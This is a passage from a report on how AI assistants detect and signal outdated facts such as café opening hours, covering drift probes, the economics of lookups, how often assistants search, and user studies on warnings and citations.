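The café example shows why these methods fail. The model gave Rosa, the previous owner, a probability of 95%, so the entropy is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or 0.20. Suppose the same model gives a museum's true founding year a probability of 60% and a wrong year 40%, because few pages mention either. The entropy is then 0.67. A program that checked the most uncertain answers first would look up the founding year, which is correct and can't change, before it looked up the café's owner, even though Rosa has already sold the café.

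A model's confidence reflects how strongly its training text supports an answer, so it doesn't fall when a business is sold after the cutoff. Asking the same question several times won't reveal the change either, because the model will give the same outdated name each time. In Elbadry and colleagues' data, a program that flagged only the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of those naming someone whose term had ended before the cutoff. The model was more certain of 31% of those outdated answers than of a typical correct one.

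Models can recognise a new event as unknown more easily than a changed fact, because they have an old answer to give for the changed fact. When Pęzik and colleagues asked about news from after the models' measured cutoffs, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, but gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%.

Hidden states also contain information about whether a wrong answer is outdated or invented. Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe to separate names that had once been correct from names that matched nobody in the fact's history, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This distinction was hard to make from the wording of ChatGPT's ropeway time. However, the sample was small for some models, with only 18 outdated answers of this kind from Qwen2.5-7B. An unmatched name may also be real but missing from Wikidata, as the Bali audit found with unmatched cafés.

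### What the probe may be measuring

A model cannot have learned about a sale that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must be using something that predicts change. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether this could be how often the fact had changed in the past, by applying the constant-rate formula to each fact's history before the cutoff. For the 92% of questions about facts that had changed before, the formula's AUROC was 0.709 and the probe's was 0.905. The formula cannot rank facts with no earlier change, but the probe's AUROC on them was 0.777.

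The formula scored 0.652 and the probe 0.808 on ownership, the kind of fact closest to who owns a café. Each scored lower on ownership than on any of the other three kinds of fact.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. The wording of the questions can't explain this difference, but the probes may explain part of it, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. The researchers do not establish which features of the training data produce the signal.

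The results are less promising for small cafés. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's office-holders or owners appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest (up to about 41). Many cafés would fall into the lowest quarter or have no dated mentions at all.

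Opening hours and prices would also be new kinds of fact for the probe. In an extended test with 18 kinds of fact, probes trained on 17 averaged 0.821 on the kind left out. Probes trained on only the original four averaged 0.785 on the other 14. The signal carries over to some extent, but the new kinds were things like corporate structure, honours and sports teams, all from Wikidata.

All six models are small, with at most 9 billion weights, and their cutoffs are between September 2022 and June 2024. A developer needs access to the hidden states to compute a probe's score, which rules out most apps built on another company's model. Researchers also had to train the probe to extract the signal. Nobody has shown that the models can report this signal when asked, or that they use it when they answer.

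### When a lookup is worth its cost

An estimate of change becomes useful once the assistant compares it with what is at stake. It should look a fact up when

p × C > L

where p is the probability that the fact has changed, C is the cost of giving the old answer, and L is the cost of the lookup. *To Call or Not to Call*, a May 2026 framework for tool use in general, likewise asks of each call *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) whether it is necessary, beneficial and worth its cost.

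Suppose a model learned a museum's opening hours 18 months ago. At the 20% a year assumed earlier, there is a 28% chance that they have changed. If a wasted trip costs the user $20, answering from memory has an expected cost of 0.28 × $20, or $5.60. A Google Maps lookup costs 2.5 cents, and the user's wait might add the same again, so L is about 5 cents. This is far below $5.60, so the assistant should clearly check.

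The museum's founding date can't change, although a historian might occasionally correct it. If the chance of a correction in 18 months is 1 in 10,000 and a wrong date costs the user $1, the expected cost is a hundredth of a cent. The assistant can then answer from memory if it remembers the date correctly. But if there is a 10% chance that it has the wrong year, the expected cost is 10 cents and a lookup is worthwhile. A fuller version of the rule therefore replaces p with the total chance of error, which is 1 minus Zhang and Choi's adjusted confidence. For the museum's hours, the total chance of error is 35%, compared with 28% for p.

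Under the simple rule, almost everything a visitor might act on is worth checking. If a lookup costs 5 cents and a mistake costs $20, checking is worthwhile once the chance that the fact has changed passes 0.25%. For opening hours, that takes about four days.

That assumes the lookup always returns the right answer, and models often follow outdated pages. Suppose a search corrects 90% of the outdated closing times but replaces 5% of the correct ones with wrong ones. The benefit of checking the museum's hours is then

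$20 × (0.28 × 0.90 − 0.72 × 0.05) = $4.32

This is still far more than 5 cents. But for recently confirmed hours, searching can do more harm than good because of bad results. The break-even age of the information rises from four days to about three months. The quality of the search matters much more to this decision than its price.

### Checking one answer in five

Sometimes an assistant can make only a fixed number of lookups, perhaps because a service limits requests or because users won't wait. It then has to rank its answers and check those at the top. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this by allowing lookups for 20% of questions, and compared several ways of choosing which questions to check.

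| How the program chose which answers to check | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 24% |
| A probe trained to predict correctness | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first token | 45% |
| The fact's past rate of change | 49% |
| The drift probe | 63% |

Overall accuracy improved less, reaching 76.5% with the drift probe, 73.0% with first-token uncertainty and 71.7% with random checks. Every lookup in the simulation returned the correct answer from Wikidata, so a real search engine would produce smaller gains.

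First-token uncertainty found 45% of the outdated facts, which seems odd given that its AUROC for detecting drift was about 0.53. It may have ranked changed facts high when the model had no firm answer and low when the model was confident in an outdated one. A second simulation, which counted only errors in which the model named someone from the fact's real history, fits this explanation. With the same budget, the drift probe found 66% of these errors on average, and no confidence-based method found more than 34%.

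For a local assistant, the past rate of change may be the most practical choice in the table, because it doesn't need access to the model. Few cafés have a dated history of owners or opening hours, but a developer could use typical rates for each kind of fact instead. Ranked by these rates, prices would come first, then opening hours, then closures. The developer should then multiply each rate by the harm a mistake would do, which could move closures to the top. Elbadry and colleagues counted every error equally, so their results don't show how well such a ranking would work.

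### Whether a model knows today's date

All these estimates depend on how much time has passed. If a model treats its training cutoff as the present, it will put the elapsed time at zero and estimate no chance that a fact has expired, even one that changes every month.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's default year in two ways. They asked it for the current year, and they also gave it sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" to see whether it continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The implied current year is the first one for which the past tense is no longer the more likely choice. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one of the end of the training data.

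A developer can easily change the year a model gives, but the year its verb tenses imply is much harder to change. Researchers trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, with the current year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. The model gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-27B always gave the right year, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time.

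The test was harsh, since the years ran from 1900 to 2250 and a deployed assistant usually has to move forward by only a year or two. When OLMo2-1B's prompt gave the year as 2029, both measures moved to 2029. Van Adrichem and colleagues also didn't test whether using the wrong tense leads models to give outdated facts. Their results are consistent with the Vietnamese address test, in which models usually gave the old province even with today's date in the system prompt.

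A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by having ordinary software subtract the date of the information from today's date and give the model the result. For facts the model learned in training, the date of the information is uncertain. Grok-4 reported a cutoff about a year too early, which would make it overestimate how much time has passed and search more than necessary.

### Searching too rarely and too often

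Assistants given the same questions differ widely in when they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to four models with web search available. Another model rated the factuality of the answers on a scale up to 5. When a model had chosen to search, the researchers also reran the prompt on that model with search switched off.

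| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Factuality with search | Factuality without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched nearly six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but Claude's factuality score was slightly lower with search than without. These scores are rough, since the model that assigned them came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

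Part of the variation comes from the developer's instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 of the prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so the model seems to matter more.

Models scored higher on the prompts where they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. That may be true, but those prompts could also have been easier. A better test would be to force the models to search on the same prompts and check whether their answers change.

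Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used questions for which it was clearer whether a model should search. Half of their 400 multiple-choice questions covered general knowledge, and half covered news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones.

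Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions where it did not search, so it often seems to have recognised that it lacked the answer but still not searched for it. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is not quite fair, because Mistral was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, and a programming error left that instruction out of GPT-5 mini's prompt. But Grok received the same instruction and still searched on most of the news questions.

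The wording of a question also affected whether models searched. When a news question included a year or a word such as "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without such a cue, the rates fell to 82% and 77%, and Mistral's fell from 34% to 2%. Pathirage and Srijomkwan noticed this pattern afterwards, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. The pattern is still worrying for local facts, because people usually don't mention a date when they ask what time a café closes.

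Some requests depend on a changeable fact without asking for it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL needed intervention. The model relied on outdated, less protective US standards and expressed no doubt, although 15 µg/dL had become the EU's limit in February 2024. Similarly, a plan for a day out in Hiroshima depends on the time of the ropeway's last car, even if the user never mentions it.

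Travel questions do at least lead to more searches than many other questions. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of four chatbots. In the ChatGPT conversations, travel prompts led to a search more often than health prompts did, and searches became more common over time across all topics.

Telling models to search more also has drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining to answer questions that don't. If no page names a kiosk's owner, an assistant that keeps searching may eventually name the owner of a different kiosk. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that six models were good at calling tools when a task required it but often called them when it did not.

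Prompts that discourage unnecessary tool calls can also stop useful ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), reducing tool use through prompts lowered accuracy much more per call avoided on hard tasks than on easy ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described tool calls without making them.

For local facts, a developer could give part of the decision to a program instead of the model. The program would scan each draft answer for a named business's hours, price, owner or status and look up any that the assistant had not already checked. It would work even when the question has no word such as "recent", and it would catch a closing time inside an itinerary. It would need an exception for questions about the past, such as who owned the café in 2019. A plan can also rely on a closing time without stating it, so the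 program would have to check the opening hours of every place on the itinerary.

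## Telling the user that a claim may be out of date

Looking up a fact doesn't always settle it. The search may return only an old page, or two pages that disagree, and the assistant then has to decide how much of this to tell the user.

### Four ways to give a closing time

Suppose a user asks on 1 April when Tomas's café closes. The assistant finds a copy of the café's website, crawled on 10 March, that lists the closing time as 18:00. But the café has been closing at 17:00 since 1 March. The assistant could answer in at least four ways.

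| Form | Answer | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare time | "It closes at 18:00." | A time, with no sign of its age |
| General disclaimer | "It closes at 18:00. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | The same time, and a fact about AI that applies to every answer |
| Source and date | "The café's website listed 18:00 on 10 March." | Where the time came from, and that the copy is three weeks old |
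| Specific doubt and a check | "The café's website lists 18:00, but its business profile, updated on 3 March, gives 17:00. Call before going if you would arrive after 16:30." | Which hour is in doubt, why, and how to settle it |

The first two answers are false. The third is true even though the café now closes earlier, because it reports only what the website listed on a particular day. A user who plans to arrive at 17:30 still has to decide whether to rely on opening hours that are three weeks old. The fourth answer makes that decision much easier, but the assistant can give it only if it has found the second source.

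The date in the third answer is also easy to misread, because it shows when the page was crawled, not when anyone last confirmed the hours. If the assistant has no better date, it could tell the user that the website lists 18:00 but doesn't show how recent that is.

A model's training cutoff is an even worse substitute. An early version of ChatGPT answered that the United Kingdom was a member of the European Union "until my last knowledge update in September 2021". The country had left in January 2020, so the answer was already wrong as of that date, and including the date made it look more carefully checked.

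### Precision and recall of warnings

A general disclaimer may teach a new user that assistants make mistakes, but it carries no information about any particular answer. Suppose 12 of 100 answers are outdated, which is about the share of businesses that would close within 18 months at 8% a year. Putting the same warning on all 100 answers gives the user no more information than mentioning the risk once, and they still can't tell which 12 to check.

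Two measures describe how well warnings pick out the outdated answers:

precision = outdated answers with a warning / all answers with a warning

recall = outdated answers with a warning / all outdated answers

The table compares four made-up policies for the same 100 answers.

| Policy | Warnings | Outdated answers with a warning | Precision | Recall | Outdated share of answers without a warning |
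|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 12% |
| Always warn | 100 | 12 | 12% | 100% | No such answers |
| Warn broadly | 20 | 9 | 45% | 75% | 4% |
| Warn strictly | 6 | 5 | 83% | 42% | 7% |

Under the broad policy, 12% of all answers are outdated, compared with 45% of answers that carry a warning and about 4% of those that don't. The presence or absence of a warning therefore helps a user decide whether to call and check.

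The best policy depends on what a check costs. Suppose a wasted trip costs $20, a call costs $2 of the user's time, users call whenever they see a warning, and the call always gets the right answer. Without warnings, the 12 outdated answers cost $240. Warning about everything costs $200 in calls, though users probably wouldn't make all 100. The broad policy costs $100 ($40 for 20 calls and $60 for the three errors it misses), and the strict one costs $152.

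If a call costs $10, perhaps because the user doesn't speak the language, the broad policy costs $260, which is worse than giving no warnings. The strict policy is now the best, at $200. An assistant that warns too often can therefore do more harm than good, even when nearly half of its warnings are right.

A deployed assistant might not be able to match either policy. The drift probe detected 63% of outdated facts by flagging a fifth of the answers. The same performance here would mean 20 warnings, about 38% of them correct, but the probe's results came from small open models and facts with a well-documented history.

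### What providers tell their assistants to do

The most detailed policy among these providers is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists outdated information, "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances", as a reason to express uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, models should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and warn more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences. By that standard, a warning is more important for the time of the last ropeway car off a mountain than for a florist's closing time.

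OpenAI ranks outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its suggested wording includes "If my information is up to date". That phrase is close to a general disclaimer, since it gives the user neither a date nor a reason for doubt.

In a better example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer comes from a web search and gives a date and a source, while the rejected answer presents a figure from the 2022 census as the current population. The same part of the document recommends round numbers and words such as "about" for uncertain quantities. This works for populations but not for closing times, because "around 18:00" doesn't help when the café now closes at 17:00.

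The policy on uncertainty is a guideline. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank guidelines last in authority, below instructions from developers and users, so the developer of a travel app could tell the model to leave the warnings out. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

OpenAI's help pages leave more of the checking to the user. *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that search results and citations can be outdated, and advises users to open a cited source and "review when it was published or updated". If a result looks wrong, users can ask for another search with a specific source, date or location. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains the knowledge cutoff and warns that a confident answer may still be wrong. This advice is sensible, but users have to visit the help pages to see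 it.

Google's advice to the public is similarly general. Its help pages warn that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tell searchers to check important information in more than one place, according to Fea's *When AI gets your business details wrong (and how to fix it)*, a blog post for a company that sells AI-monitoring tools to businesses. Checking a second source helps only if that source didn't copy the first. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude's knowledge, according to the technology magazine Stuff, one of them for when that knowledge is most complete and reliable. Those dates help users judge answers that Claude gives from memory, but they don't indicate the age of a closing time that Claude found on a web page.

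### Do assistants follow these policies?

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the *Model Spec* is partly a target and that its models do not yet follow it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published the same month, describes OpenAI's test of how closely they follow it. GPT-5 Thinking graded each model's answers, including its own, to 596 prompts. It rated 72% of GPT-4o's answers as compliant, 89% of its own and 87% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's.

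These figures cover the whole document, including its rules on tone and dangerous requests, and there is no separate score for warnings about outdated information. Such a score would be very rough anyway, because there are fewer than three prompts for each of the 225 clauses. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

None of the studies in the earlier sections measured how often assistants warn users, without being asked, that a shop's hours, prices or owner may have changed. The closest evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro objected only 30% of the time when a question assumed something that the conversation had already shown to be outdated.

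A direct test would be simple to design but slow to carry out. Researchers could phone several hundred shops to learn which had recently changed their hours and which had not, ask an assistant about all of them, and count the warnings in each group to calculate precision and recall.

### How users respond to sources and uncertainty

A warning or a source is useful only if it changes what people do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included links to sources, an explanation, both, or neither.

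The table shows how often participants' own final answers were right. The last column applies these results to an assistant that is right 88% of the time, as in the example of 100 answers.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | If the assistant is right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 71% |
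| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 73% |

Sources helped whether Theta was right or wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept its answers, including wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best protection against wrong answers, but sources with an explanation do better overall once an assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. The last column is a rough guide, because people might have trusted a more accurate assistant more.

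Each participant saw four answers with links, and 189 of the 308 didn't click on any of them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, though this was higher than the 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening a source may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may click more.

When an assistant gives a business's closing time, it should include the date of that information in the answer itself, because most users will not open the source to see it.

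The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and several participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible. A link to an old directory page could make an outdated time more convincing in the same way. Citations can also point to the wrong page. When the Columbia Journalism Review tested ChatGPT's search in 2024, more than a third of the responses included an incorrect citation, though newer versions have probably improved.

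Confidence displays have worked less well than sources. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, which was shown to one group as a single score for the whole answer, to another as a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and to the third as shading on individual words.

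None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without one got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The shading made people agree with the model more often (73.0% of the time, up from 67.4%). The diagram made them check less. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions instead of 34.2%. They also clicked fewer links, but the paper's figures for clicks are inconsistent, so the size of that effect is unclear.

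Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, a detailed warning could backfire by making an answer look already checked. But the scores came from a model that is often confident when it is wrong, so the experiment is better evidence against showing people unreliable scores than against warnings in general.

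The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. They also cite research in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. General disclaimers may therefore make users more cautious, though they can't show which answers call for caution.

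None of this research tested as-of dates or opening hours. The participants in the two main experiments answered quiz questions at a computer, where checking took a minute or two. Someone on the street with a phone might check less, or might check more because a wrong answer could mean a wasted trip.

### Are warnings worth the annoyance?

Many users dislike hedging. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", a change it attributes to user feedback. A user who asks when a shop closes wants a time, and an assistant that replies with a paragraph about its limitations is slower to use than a search engine.

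Telling the user to "please check with the business" is also unfair, because it moves the work to the user and to whoever answers the phone there. If a lookup costs a few cents and a wasted trip costs $20, the assistant should do the lookup itself and warn the user only about any doubt that remains.

These are good arguments against general disclaimers but much weaker ones against dates. "17:00, according to the café's profile on 3 March" is only eight words longer than the bare time. The date also lets users decide for themselves whether to check, so someone driving for an hour can call first while someone passing the door can ignore the date. Dates remain informative even when every answer has one, because they differ from one answer to the next.

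A date may not be enough, because users may not know that a two-year-old price is far more likely to be wrong than a two-year-old address. An assistant that must always supply a date may also invent one, or use the date of the last crawl. A reasonable default would be to give the source and date whenever the assistant has them, and to add an explicit warning only when it has a specific reason, such as two sources that conflict or a price old enough that it has probably changed. No experiment has shown that this works better for users, but it avoids most of the burden that people complain about.

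### Does a disclaimer protect a company?

A café or an airline that runs its own chatbot has less excuse for an outdated answer than the provider of a general assistant does, because it sets the terms that the chatbot describes. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim.

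Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this because customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's site is less reliable than another.

PYMNTS describes the policy as invented, but the reasoning should apply equally to an expired one, since the customer can't tell the difference. The reasoning also counts against a company that hopes to rely on a disclaimer such as "check our website for current terms".

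*Moffatt* did not involve a prominent disclaimer next to the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. A clear notice could make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the answer, and a specific one ("these fares were last updated in January") would probably help the company more than a general one. The later German rulings against Google are consistent with *Moffatt* because they treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, but they concern a search engine's claims about other people, not a company's description of its own terms.
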